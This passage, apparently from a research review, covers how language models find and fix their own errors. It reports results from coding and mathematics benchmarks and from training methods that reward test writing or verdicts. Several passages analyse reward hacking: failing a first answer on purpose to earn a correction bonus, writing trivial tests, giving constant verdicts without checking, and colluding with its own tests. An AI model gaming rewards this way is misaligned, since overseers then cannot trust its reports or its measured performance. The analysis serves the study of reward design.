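This fits Sinha and colleagues' view that models are worse at finding their mistakes than at fixing them. But the researchers derived most of the checklists from reference answers, so directions to fix a missed criterion could reveal part of the solution as well as the location of the mistake. If a criterion is that an essay applies a certain legal rule, a model that reads it no longer has to discover that the rule matters. Some of the 80-point gain therefore measures how well the model follows instructions. The finding that models failed to improve without directions doesn't have this problem, though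 it comes from 2025 models and varied with the task. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to competition mathematics but gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench.

Models did better when the mistake came from another model. Silver and colleagues had seven open-weight models write the first 100 tokens (word pieces) of a solution to a math problem. Another model then inserted an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the first model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it. On grade-school problems, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell only from 96% to 89%. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 43%, and that of Command R7B, the smallest model, fell from 88% to 11%.

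These errors often contradicted the problem statement, which the model could still read. In one example, the altered solution used an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, and the model noticed that the problem gave the rate as 1.2.

The style of the text also mattered. The reasoning model QwQ solved 66% of the problems when it continued an altered version of its own opening, but 24% when the opening came from another model. Silver and colleagues suggest that its self-checking depends on text in a familiar style. So a model can be worse at correcting its own beliefs and still be better at correcting text in its own style.

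A right final answer also doesn't prove that the model noticed the error, because the model may have ignored the altered line and worked from the original problem. Silver and colleagues' accuracy figures combine these two cases. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates them in a similar experiment and reports self-correction in 27% of the altered solutions.

### Instructions to refute

If models can find faults but seldom look for them, telling them to try to refute their answers might be enough. In *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression*, İşcan (2026) tested 26 ways of reworking a model's programs after it had written them, without further training. With the same amount of computation, none reliably beat submitting the first program that passed the visible tests. Some methods asked the model to refute its program and revise it. Others searched for counterexamples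 and gave them to the model, or discarded programs that failed extra checks. The models were very small (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters in the main tests) and wrote eight programs per task.

Part of the reason is that the visible tests left little for the other methods to catch. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the baseline solved 126 of the 164 problems in HumanEval+. Choosing by majority behaviour solved 127, and a perfect choice among the programs that passed the visible tests would have solved 133. On 30 harder tasks, the model wrote 16 programs for each, but on 16 of the tasks none was correct, so no method of choosing among them could have helped. Checks also rejected correct programs, and one elimination method rejected 47 of 170.

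The only accuracy gain came from recovering correct programs that the evaluation software had discarded, not from refutation. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B often wrote such programs, for example with the wrong function name, and recovering them raised its score on HumanEval+ from 29 to 41. A model that fixed the name in a second round could seem to have corrected its reasoning, so a study of self-correction has to rule out such repairs.

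The result may not hold for stronger models or weaker tests. On HumanEval+, the visible tests were the entire original test suite, which is far more than most users supply. İşcan expects checking to help more where visible tests let more wrong programs through. It is also hard to tell whether the method is useless or the models were too weak to use it. The best model on REFUTE in 2025 was much larger than these and still rarely found a counterexample.

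*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries a similar idea with much stronger models in a simulated world. The agent first learns a theory that works on a few cases and fails elsewhere. It then has 200 actions, such as reading an instrument or altering an object, to find out why. It earns credit for each of 18 findings if it produces the evidence and writes the inference in its notes. When eleven models had to build the replacement theory on their own, they rejected the old theory's central assumption in 46% of episodes on average. None proposed the hidden entity that the correct theory requires.

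Five of the models also worked with a program that listed rival explanations, recorded what each predicted, and screened the next test by which explanations it could refute. With the program, episodes in which the agent never altered anything fell from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39, but the agents made only 0.26 more findings on average (uncertainty interval −0.03 to 0.56). Occasionally asking a model to criticise its own account added 0.23 findings and took about a twentieth as many extra model calls as the program.

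The instruction to refute thus led the agents to run more tests but added little to their understanding. The main obstacle seems to have been finding a new theory, which was hard in this experiment. Agents often rejected the old theory and then failed to build another, which fits this explanation better than the alternative that they chose poor tests. Because the experiment uses a single invented world, it doesn't show how often this obstacle arises in ordinary programming or mathematics.

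### From a benchmark score to a self-check

REFUTE and UOJ-Bench contain only faulty programs, so the model knows, or can safely assume, that each program has an error. A model checking its own answer must first decide whether there is one. Deng and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters that was not trained for this task. On the hard part of UOJ-Bench, it correctly called 88% of the programs wrong but could break only 11%. Calling every program wrong would have scored 100% on the verdicts. On the hard part of USACO-Judge, where a third of the programs are correct, the same model scored 65%, slightly below the 67% it would have scored by calling every program wrong.

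A further problem for good solvers is that even an accurate check can flag more right answers than wrong ones, because most of their answers are right. Suppose 95 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and its check flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. On average, it will flag 4.5 wrong answers and 9.5 right ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged answers are correct. If the model revises them all, it may do more harm than good.

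Human contestants wrote all the programs in REFUTE and UOJ-Bench, and Xu, Zhou and colleagues note that models may make different kinds of mistakes. A model has also often done some checking before it gives its final answer, which removes the faults it can easily see. A high score at finding other people's mistakes may therefore overstate how well a model would find its own.

The results so far are consistent with this but don't establish it. The high scores come from large 2026 models examining work they mostly hadn't written, while the small gains on models' own answers come from older or much smaller models that also had to fix the mistakes they found. The difference could be due to who made the mistake, how capable the model was, or whether it had to fix the mistake.

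A fair comparison would give one model its own faulty programs and other authors' programs with equally well-hidden faults, mixed with correct programs from both sources. USACO-Judge has some of the material for this. Its programs come from five human programmers and five language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which Deng and colleagues also tested as a checker. Their main scores combine results on programs from all the authors. Comparing how well Opus 4.8 detects faults in its own programs and in equally difficult programs by others would help to measure how much sharing the author's mistakes impairs its checking.

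## Training experiments with tests that can be run

Researchers can reward a model directly for writing good tests, because a computer can run each test against a program known to be correct. Models trained this way write much better tests. Most of the benefit appears when a model writes many programs and uses its tests to choose one, while a single program improves less. Where researchers compared this method with ordinary training on programming problems, the ordinary training accounted for most of that smaller improvement.

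### Soundness first, counterexamples second

Xu and colleagues applied their method, Test Cases Scaling (TCS), to two small reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used programming contest problems from a collection called TACO.

Each training step mixes two kinds of prompt. A solver prompt contains a problem, and the model's program earns 1 if it passes all the tests that come with the problem and 0 otherwise. A test-writing prompt contains a problem and a program the same model wrote shortly before, and asks for one test of a given type: basic, boundary, unusual or very large. The model replies with an input and an expected output. GRPO then updates the model on both kinds of attempt.

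The programs in the test-writing prompts come from the rolling store of the solver's recent work. In the first stage, any program that runs may enter the store, right or wrong. A test with input $I$ and expected output $O$ earns

$$R_1 = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C^*(I) = O \text{ and } (I,O) \notin E,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $C^*$ is the reference solution and $E$ is the set of example tests in the problem statement. The second condition stops the model from copying an example.

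The second stage begins when about 75% of the tests in the training batches are sound. The 7-billion-parameter model got there at step 40 of 200, and the smaller one at step 200 of 450. Xu and colleagues then empty the store and admit only programs that run but fail at least one of the problem's own tests. For a wrong program $C$, the reward becomes

$$R_2 = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C^*(I) = O,\; C(I) \neq O \text{ and } (I,O) \notin E,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

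The wrong program counts as failing if it crashes or times out. In the earlier bound, the first stage lowers α and the second raises δ.

One test that earned the second reward was for a problem that lists some of the scores recorded during a football match and asks how many times the score could have been level. The solver's program treated each gap between two recorded scores separately, so it counted a recorded draw twice, at the end of one gap and at the start of the next. The test writer proposed a match with recorded scores of 0–0, 2–2 and 3–3. The right answer is 4, but the program returned 5.

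In TCS, the solver's reward depends only on the tests that came with the problem. The model can therefore see the program it is testing without causing the self-collusion that Wang and colleagues describe in *Code-A1*.

After training, the model writes several programs for a new problem and one test for each program, pools the tests, and submits the program that passes the most. The table shows the percentage of problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved when it chose among 16 programs on TACO and 32 on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of newer contest problems.

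| Training | TACO, one program | TACO, chosen by own tests | LiveCodeBench, one program | LiveCodeBench, chosen by own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.36 | 18.67 | 28.56 | 43.01 |
| Imitation | 18.92 | 27.32 | 32.14 | 44.67 |
| TCS | 24.09 | 35.35 | 37.03 | 48.79 |

TCS did better than the imitation baseline, even though the baseline's training examples came from a larger model and included tests that agreed with the reference solution and exposed a wrong program. This suggests that a model learns more from practice on its own current errors than from a fixed set of good examples.

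Comparing 35.35 with 24.09 overstates the benefit of the tests, because the higher figure requires 16 programs and 16 tests. A separate reward model, trained to score answers, reached 31.11 when choosing among the same 16 programs. On LiveCodeBench, choosing by tests added 14.5 points before training but only 11.8 after. The trained model solved more problems in total, but the evidence that its tests had become more useful comes mainly from TACO, where the gain from choosing by tests rose from 4.3 to 11.3 points.

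### What each part of the training contributes

Xu and colleagues also tried skipping the first stage and training the test writer with the second reward from the start. It earned almost no reward for many steps, as expected when rewards are rare. They published only the reward curve for this experiment, not the resulting model's benchmark score. The first stage therefore speeds up learning, but nobody knows how much it improves the final model.

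The opposite experiment kept the first stage, which trains a model to write sound tests, and dropped the second, which trains it to write tests that break programs. The researchers gave each model one trusted test per TACO problem. With both stages, choosing programs by the trusted test alone gave a correct one 36.26% of the time, and adding the model's own tests raised this to 39.40%, a gain of 3.1 points. With the first stage only, adding the model's tests raised the figure from 35.83% to 36.70%, a gain of 0.9 points. The trusted test came from the set later used to grade the programs, so all four percentages are somewhat too high, but the comparison between them is fair.

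The most informative comparison covers only the smaller model. It separates the effects of practice at solving and practice at testing by comparing training on solving alone with training on both, using the same number of training steps.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | TACO, one program | TACO, chosen among 16 by own tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.63 | 5.78 |
| Solving only | 11.16 | 11.92 |
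| Test writing only | 7.85 | 15.35 |
| Both (TCS) | 12.31 | 20.52 |

Adding test writing to ordinary training raised the score for a single program by 1.2 points and the score for a chosen program by 8.6. Training on test writing alone, with no reward for solving, also improved single programs a little, so some of the skill carries over to solving. The larger model's score rose from 14.36 to 24.09, but without the same comparison for that model, it is unknown how much of the rise came from learning to test.

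Models' own tests worked better for choosing among their programs than an outside writer's tests did, although a model's tests might be expected to miss its own mistakes. The TCS model's programs scored 20.52 with its own tests and 18.79 with tests from the model trained only on test writing. For the 7-billion-parameter model, tests from CodeRM-8B, a test writer from another model family that had learned by imitation, gave 23.67, slightly below submitting a single program. A test writer's independence from the solver doesn't help if its tests are weak. These results don't show how many shared mistakes remain, because tests that are better on average can still miss an error that their writer also makes.

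The reward also depends only on the test, not on the reasoning behind it. Xu and colleagues print the reasoning for a test about a card game in which a player lays down a card and may then pick up a lower one from the table. The faulty program assumed that every play must pick up a card, but it had passed all the public tests. The trained model found a deal in which the first player has nothing to pick up, and correctly predicted that this player would win. But its reasoning let the opponent use a 1 to pick up a 2, which reverses the rule, and then treated the opponent's hand as empty anyway, so the two errors cancelled out. The problem has only two possible answers, so a guess would have been right half the time, and a correct guess would have earned the same training reward.

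### Two models in competition, or one in both roles

UTRL trains two models against each other. In this method, which Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, the test writer reads only the problem and produces a whole set of tests at once. Its reward is

$$R = \lambda D + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{S}{\max(n,\tau)},$$

where $D$ is the share of the solver's programs that fail at least one sound test, $S$ is the number of sound tests, $n$ is the total number of tests, $\tau$ is a minimum size for the set, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. A reference solution decides which tests are sound.

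Without a minimum size, the soundness part of the reward would be the share of tests that are sound, so a single trivial test would earn the full amount. With a minimum of ten, it would earn a tenth. When Lee and colleagues removed the minimum, the model ended up writing a handful of trivial tests. When they removed the soundness part entirely, more than half of the model's tests had wrong expected outputs, compared with less than 35% under the full reward.

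The solver then trains to pass the sound tests, and the two models take turns training. After the solver's first round, the share of its programs that the test writer could expose fell from 0.63 to 0.38, because counterexamples become rarer as a solver improves. Further training of the test writer raised the share to 0.45.

To evaluate the tests, Lee and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-8B, write 32 programs for each of 945 TACO problems. About 8% of the programs were fully correct. Using Qwen3-4B's tests to choose among them raised this to 9.8% before UTRL training and 14.9% after it. Tests from OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 raised it to 13.7%, and the dataset's own tests raised it to 21.0%, so the trained model's tests gave roughly half the improvement that the dataset's tests did. A solver trained on the generated tests scored 15.3%, close to the 15.9% for one trained on the dataset's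 tests, although unsound generated tests had first been removed using a reference solution.

CURE, the co-evolution method of Wang and colleagues, trains one model to write both programs and tests. It needs trusted tests but no reference solution, because programs that pass all the trusted tests can serve as the reference. Across five benchmarks and two sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of sound tests rose by 37.8 points on average. Accuracy with one program rose by 5.3 points, and accuracy with the best of 16 programs by 9.0.

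Those three numbers fit the pattern in TCS, and individual results are more extreme. On Codeforces problems, the share of the 14-billion-parameter model's tests that were sound rose from 20.7% to 82.3%, while its accuracy with a single program rose from 7.3% to 12.1%.

A sound test, meaning one that all the correct programs pass, can still fail to catch wrong programs. CURE compared a simple reward for any sound test with its full reward, which increases with each wrong program that a sound test catches. Under the simple reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the sound tests and 14.7% of the unsound ones. Under the full reward, they passed 36.5% and 9.1%. The figures for unsound tests matter more for self-verification, because when a wrong program passes an unsound test, the program and the test share a mistake. The full reward cut the rate of these shared mistakes by more than a third.

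Lee and colleagues compared UTRL and CURE using the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B. When the resulting tests were used to choose among programs written by Qwen3-8B, UTRL reached 14.1% and CURE 9.7%. UTRL may have done better because it rewards sets of tests that work together, while CURE scores each test on its own. Lee and colleagues developed UTRL and used their own measure, so this is weaker evidence than a third-party comparison would be.

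### Writing a checker instead of an expected output

All these methods require the test writer to work out the right output for its input, which can be as hard as solving the problem. *HarnessLLM* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having the model write code that generates inputs and checks whether the program's outputs are acceptable. For a sorting program, the code can check that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. For the knapsack program, it could generate hundreds of small random cases and find the best load in each by trying every combination of items, so the model would never have to calculate a load itself.

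The model first learns to imitate successful testing code written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning then uses a reference solution and a buggy program for each problem. Testing code gets a reward of 1 if the reference solution passes and the buggy program fails. It gets 0.1 if its inputs are valid and at least one makes the two programs give different outputs, but its checks wrongly fail the reference solution or pass the buggy program. All other testing code gets 0. The small reward gives the model something to learn from while full successes are still rare.

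Liu and colleagues trained a second copy of the same model, Qwen3-4B, in the same way but with ordinary input-output pairs instead of testing code, so the two copies differed only in the form of the test. They then tried both on buggy programs from a stronger model whose mistakes neither had seen in training. On Codeforces problems, testing code correctly exposed 37.9% of the bugs, compared with 32.4% for input-output pairs. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 37.2% and 33.3%.

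After training by imitation alone, testing code was often worse than pairs. On an easier set of Codeforces bugs, testing code exposed 46.0% of the bugs and pairs exposed 59.5%, largely because almost half of the testing code rejected the correct program. Longer code has more places for an error. The extra flexibility of testing code became an advantage only with reinforcement learning, which gives tests that reject a correct program at most a tenth of the full reward.

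Even after training, the model's main weakness was checking the output. On the harder Codeforces bugs, it produced an input that triggered the bug in 67.3% of attempts, but it also judged the outputs correctly in only 37.9%. A benchmark such as REFUTE, which requires only the input, would have scored the model at 67.3%.

### Testing in the middle of an answer

The methods so far use tests to choose among finished programs, but *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses them for repair. The model writes a program, writes tests for it, sees the test results, and revises the program, for up to three turns in training.

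ReVeal rewards each turn separately. It rewards a program for passing more of the dataset's tests than the previous version did. It rewards a set of tests for the share that the reference solution passes, plus any improvement in the next program. Every training problem therefore needs both a reference solution and a test suite. A program's reward never includes the score of the tests that follow it, because the model could then write a trivial program just to make correct tests easy to write.

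On LiveCodeBench, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with ReVeal solved 42.4% of the problems, compared with 36.5% for the same starting model after ordinary reinforcement learning. The share of the ReVeal model's tests that were sound rose from about 50% to nearly 90% during training.

But the ReVeal model's first program was right 36.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as the ordinary model's only program. Nearly all the gain came from revising the program over as many as 19 turns with a code interpreter, which the ordinary model didn't have. Jin and colleagues ran a more revealing comparison on a second starting model. Ordinary training reached 33.9%. Letting the model run, test and revise its program, with a reward only for the final version, raised the score by 3.6 points to 37.5%. Adding rewards for tests and for each turn raised it another half point to 38.0%, a difference small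 enough to be chance.

The revisions made fewer than 1 in 500 correct programs wrong, so the model avoided the harm that Huang and colleagues saw when models reviewed their answers without outside feedback.

### Training without a verified solution

*EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of two methods that reduce the need for an answer key. A language model rewrites existing contest problems into harder ones and drafts tests for them. Eight other models write 64 programs for each problem. The test writer then sees some of these programs and their results, and adds tests for cases that the current tests miss or for programs that they can't tell apart. The method trains the solver on the resulting problems and tests, but doesn't train the test writer.

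After three rounds of this, the chance that one of the sampled programs passed every test had fallen from 43.80% to 31.22%. Either harder tests or incorrect ones could cause that fall, so the solver's scores after training are better evidence that the tests improved. Qwen3-4B averaged 44.8 on the coding benchmarks before training, 46.6 after training with the first version of the tests, and 49.0 after training with the last. The extra rounds of testing account for more than half of the gain.

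The rewritten problems have no verified solution, so Ruan and colleagues discard any test that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, which they assume is probably wrong. This rule also discards correct tests that almost every program fails. If 60 of the 64 knapsack programs took the densest item first, the rule would discard the correct test, "limit 9, expect 9", and keep the wrong one, "limit 9, expect 8". Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their filtering can't guarantee correct tests. *ACE* (2026), in which one model plays both solver and adversary, filters less strictly, removing only tests that every program fails.

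Of these experiments, Sol-Ver relies least on outside supervision, using no reference solutions, test suites or larger teacher model. In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write about 103,000 problems, then programs and tests for them. The model worked out each test's expected output several times and kept the most common result. If at least one program passed all the tests, the researchers assumed that the program and the tests were correct. They then trained the model to imitate these programs and tests and to prefer them to alternatives that disagreed. This is imitation and preference tuning rather than reinforcement learning, but agreement between programs and tests serves the purpose of a reward.

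Over three rounds, accuracy with a single program rose from 18.23% to 27.24% on LiveCodeBench and from 38.60% to 40.98% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The share of correctly predicted outputs on LiveCodeBench rose from 20.14% to 41.50%. In a test of a function meant to convert seconds to whole minutes, the model predicted that 3,781 seconds would give 3 in the first round, 61 in the second and 63, the correct answer, in the third.

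Agreement between a program and its tests is therefore evidence of correctness, but it has to be strict. When Lin and colleagues accepted programs that passed only some of the tests, they had twice as many training pairs, but accuracy on MBPP fell to 36.0%, below where it started. Most of the LiveCodeBench gain came from the first round of imitation, and some of that may reflect practice with the expected format. When a program and its tests share an error, Sol-Ver trains the model to repeat it.

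| Method | What earns the test writer a reward | Ground truth needed in training | Main gain and its baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS, Xu and colleagues | A sound test, then a sound test that breaks a wrong program | Reference solution and test suite | TACO, best of 16: 35.35%, against 18.67% untrained |
| UTRL, Lee and colleagues | Exposing many programs with mostly sound tests | Reference solution | TACO, best of 32: 14.9%, against 9.8% with untrained tests |
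| CURE, Wang and colleagues | Failing wrong programs while every right one passes | Test suite | Five benchmarks, best of 16: 9.0 points above untrained |
| HarnessLLM, Liu and colleagues | Testing code that only the buggy program fails | Reference solution and buggy program | New Codeforces bugs exposed: 37.9%, against 32.4% with input-output pairs |
| ReVeal, Jin and colleagues | Sound tests and a better next program | Reference solution and test suite | LiveCodeBench: 42.4% after revision, against 36.5% with ordinary training |
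| EvolveCoder, Ruan and colleagues | Nothing, since only the solver trains | Solved problems to start from, but no check on the new tests | Benchmark average: 49.0, against 44.8 untrained |
| Sol-Ver, Lin and colleagues | Agreement with a program (through imitation and preference tuning) | None | LiveCodeBench, one program: 27.24%, against 18.23% untrained |

The last column can't rank the methods, because the models, the problems and the number of attempts all differ.

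### Counterexamples to false theorems

A different kind of runnable test checks counterexamples to mathematical conjectures. For example, every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but without the condition "greater than 2", this theorem becomes a false conjecture, with 2 as a counterexample. A short program, which can be written before the counterexample is known, can confirm this by checking that 2 meets the remaining condition of being prime and that it isn't odd.

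Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, built a training set called SYMCE by removing one condition at a time from 6,748 undergraduate theorems in algebra and analysis. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected conjectures that were trivial or ill-posed and wrote a checking program for each of the others. This left 4,707 false conjectures. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions and agreed with 173.

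They trained Qwen3-4B first to imitate counterexamples and then by reinforcement learning with one of two rewards. They tested it on 201 new false conjectures and, separately, on 347 true theorems, for which the right response is to recognise that no counterexample exists.

| Training | Counterexamples found | True theorems recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Imitation | 0.35 | 0.00 |
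| Imitation, then partial-credit reward | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Imitation, then outcome-only reward | 0.46 | 0.66 |

Training by imitation hardly made the model better at finding counterexamples, and it destroyed the model's ability to recognize true theorems. Every example in the imitation data was a false statement followed by a counterexample, so the model learned to answer any statement with one. Given a true theorem about the limits of continuous functions, it offered the functions $x^n$, a textbook counterexample that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

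The researchers also asked the model directly whether each theorem was true. The untrained model correctly called 36% of them true, wrongly called 2.6% false, and ran out of space before reaching a verdict on the other 62%. After imitation training, the model wrongly called 70% of them false.

Reinforcement learning also used only false conjectures, so its repair of this fault needs explaining. The outcome-only reward is

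$$r = q - b,$$

where $q$ is 1 if the conclusion fails for the proposed object and $b$ is 1 if the computer can't evaluate the answer. The partial-credit reward is

$$r = 0.25\,h + 0.65\,q + 0.10\,f - 0.30\,a - b,$$

where $h$ is the share of the remaining conditions that the object satisfies, $f$ is 1 for correct formatting and $a$ is 1 if the model gives up. Under partial credit, a failed counterexample can earn up to 0.35, while giving up costs 0.20. The model therefore keeps offering counterexamples even when it has no good one. Under the outcome-only reward, a failed counterexample and giving up both earn 0.

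Zouak and colleagues attribute the recovery to this equality. But equal rewards alone wouldn't push a model towards giving up. The penalty for an answer that the computer can't evaluate probably does, because it makes giving up safer than attempting a complicated object. The model recognised two-thirds of the true theorems and gave up on only a tenth of the false conjectures, so it wasn't scoring well on the true theorems by giving up on everything.

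The outcome-only reward is also flawed because, as defined, it ignores the remaining conditions. In the example above, the number 4 would earn the full reward despite not being prime. About 9% of the trained model's answers on the test conjectures failed in this way.

The collapse after imitation appeared in all four training runs and in a second model, Gemma-3-4B. The advantage of the outcome-only reward is less general. When the researchers asked directly whether a theorem was true, the two rewards gave similar results (0.75 and 0.71), and which one scored higher varied between runs. Zouak and colleagues did not add true theorems to the training data because they wanted to compare the rewards on identical data. Adding them would be the obvious remedy and might work better than either reward.

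The second stage of TCS is one-sided in the same way, since every program in it is wrong. The consequences are probably milder, because a test writer given a correct program can still return a sound test that the program passes, whereas a model asked for a counterexample to a true theorem can only answer correctly by declining.

### Problems without an answer key

Nearly all of these designs need a trusted reference solution, test suite or checking program during training. New problems don't come with one, and neither does most software that people ask models to write. After training, the models work without one, and their tests were useful on problems outside the training set. But measuring that usefulness also requires known answers, so every result here comes from contest and textbook problems that somebody had already solved and whose statements determine the right answer. The trained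 models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters. Stronger models may gain less from such training or make errors that are harder to expose.

During training, ReVeal uses a reference solution to screen each test and runs the program only on the sound ones. In use, it has no reference solution and treats every test as valid. If 90% of tests are sound and errors are independent, a set of five contains at least one wrong test 41% of the time. A correct program will fail that test, and the model then has to decide for itself whether to change the program.

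## Training experiments that reward a verdict

On most mathematics problems, a model has no test to run and can only judge its answer. Researchers can train this judgement directly by rewarding verdicts that agree with the answer key. This makes small models much better at judging answers, and in several experiments it also made them slightly better at solving problems. But a model can earn this reward without checking anything, and some training runs collapsed because of this.

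### An earlier attempt without stated verdicts

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer each mathematics problem twice. Before the second attempt, the model was told that its first solution might contain an error, but not whether it did, so it had to reach a verdict without stating it. Before training, accuracy on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because the model corrected its answers to 4.6% of the problems and changed correct answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

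Rewarding the second answer didn't teach the model to correct itself. Both answers improved, but the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone, which earns as much on the training problems as real correction does. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, first trains the second answer while holding the first close to what the original model would write. It then trains both answers and adds a bonus to the second reward,

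$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After this training, the first answer was right 60.0% of the time and the second 64.4%, and the model spoiled only 1.4% of the problems. Without the bonus, the gain between attempts was 2.6 points instead of 4.4.

Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. The bonus then makes a wrong answer followed by a right one worth more (1 + α) than two right answers (2). If both attempts share the credit, the model can therefore gain reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose, much like the solver that plants a bug to expose it. This apparently didn't happen on a large scale, since first answers improved during training. Their accuracy stayed a little below the 61.8% that the researchers got by training on single answers.

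### Building the data from the model's own answers

In *Learning to Self-Verify*, Chen and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) only to judge answers. At each step, the current model wrote eight answers to each of 128 mathematics problems, and a program labeled each answer by comparing its final result with the answer key. The researchers discarded malformed and overlong answers, as well as any problem with eight wrong answers, because it was probably too hard for the model. From the rest they chose 128 answers, half right and half wrong, spread over many problems. The model then gave eight verdicts on each answer, and GRPO reinforced the verdicts that matched the label.

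The model has to train on judging answers it currently produces, because its mistakes change as it learns. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trust, But Verify* with RISE, a method that trains solving and judging together. When they instead trained the model to judge answers from a separate, finished training run, it solved problems about as well, but its verdicts were much less accurate.

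The equal split keeps the model from doing well with a constant reply, which earns only 0.5 on average. Without the split, most answers would be wrong early in training, and most might be right later. If nine in ten are wrong, a model that always replies "wrong" earns 0.9 on average without reading anything. It also has trouble leaving this habit, because eight identical verdicts get identical rewards, and GRPO learns only from differences in reward.

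Verdict accuracy can be misleading when a model gets most problems wrong. RISE raised the smallest model's average verdict accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks to 74.5%, compared with 26.8% after ordinary training. But that model solved only 24.4% of the problems, so it could have scored about 75.6% by calling every answer wrong, provided its answers were in the required format.

| RISE model and benchmark | Problems solved | Verdicts correct | Best constant verdict |
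|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, AIME 2024 | 2.9% | 85.0% | about 97% |
| 1.5 billion, MATH | 54.6% | 75.9% | about 55% |
| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 12.5% | 75.0% | about 88% |
| 7 billion, MATH | 74.8% | 83.8% | about 75% |

On MATH, where right and wrong answers were both common, the models learned to tell them apart. On AIME, a hard contest, their verdicts were less accurate than calling every answer wrong would have been. They were still more accurate than after ordinary training, when the smallest model's verdicts on AIME were correct only 5.0% of the time, although nearly all its answers were wrong.

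### Whether judging teaches solving

Chen and colleagues' most surprising finding is that their models became better at solving problems without being rewarded for solving them. The table compares 1,000 steps of ordinary training on solving, 1,000 steps of training on verdicts, and a schedule that alternates between the two. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Solving only | Verdicts only | Alternating | Average answer length, solving only | Average answer length, verdicts only |
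|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 tokens | 1,227 tokens |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 tokens | 1,936 tokens |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 tokens | 1,152 tokens |

The table leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much either kind of training helped. Chen and colleagues report one such comparison, for the smallest model with a majority vote over 32 answers. Verdict training raised its scores by only about three points. On MATH500, the model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after ordinary training and 55.2% after verdict training. On OlympiadBench, the figures were 22.4%, 23.4% and 25.8%.

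RISE provides a rough baseline for the larger models, because Liu and colleagues tested the same untrained models, though with different sampling settings. They measured 73.8% on MATH500 for the 7-billion-parameter model, which is higher than the 70.9% that Chen and colleagues report after ordinary training. Matching ordinary training may therefore have been easy on that benchmark. On the AMC 2023 contest, both kinds of training seem to have raised the model's score, from 50.6% untrained to 59.7% with verdict training and 65.3% with ordinary training.

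Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to better error detection while the model is solving a problem. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked each model to continue. The verdict-trained model recovered more often than either the untrained model or the ordinarily trained one. Similarly, models trained with RISE used words such as "verify" and "recheck" more often in their solutions. One problem asked for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The ordinarily trained model answered 222 after checking only that it was divisible by 2 and 3, not that it ended in 0, as a multiple of 30 must. The RISE model checked the last digit and answered 2220.

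A simpler explanation is that the model may judge an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results. It then earns the verdict reward when its own solution is right, so verdict training is partly ordinary problem-solving training in a different format. Both explanations could be true, and the benchmark scores don't distinguish between them.

Practice at solving problems noticeably improved verdicts only in the largest model. When the models judged solutions that another model had written, ordinary training changed the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 45.6% to 46.0%, while verdict training raised it to 62.3%. Ordinary training lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59.8% to 55.2%. It raised the largest model's accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as high as the 69.5% that model reached through verdict training. The one-way relationship that Chen and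 colleagues describe is therefore clear in their small models and doubtful in the largest. It may fade further with size, but nobody has run the same experiment on a much larger model.

### What the extra verdicts cost

Chen and colleagues gave both kinds of training the same number of steps and the same batch size, but that doesn't make the computation equal. Ordinary training needs 1,024 answers per step, while verdict training needs 1,024 answers to judge plus 1,024 verdicts, although the outputs may be shorter.

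*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second round by having the model write its answer and its verdict in one output, with a single reward for both. Training took 51% to 71% as long as with existing methods.

| Answer | Verdict "right" | Verdict "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.25 |

The model gains nothing by failing on purpose here, because a deliberate error earns at most 0.25 and an honest attempt with the verdict "wrong" earns at least that. But the rewards favour the verdict "right". If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, the verdict "right" earns 0.40 on average and "wrong" earns 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.35. A model that maximises this reward will give the verdict "right" to any answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being right, so the verdict doesn't imply that the answer is probably right.

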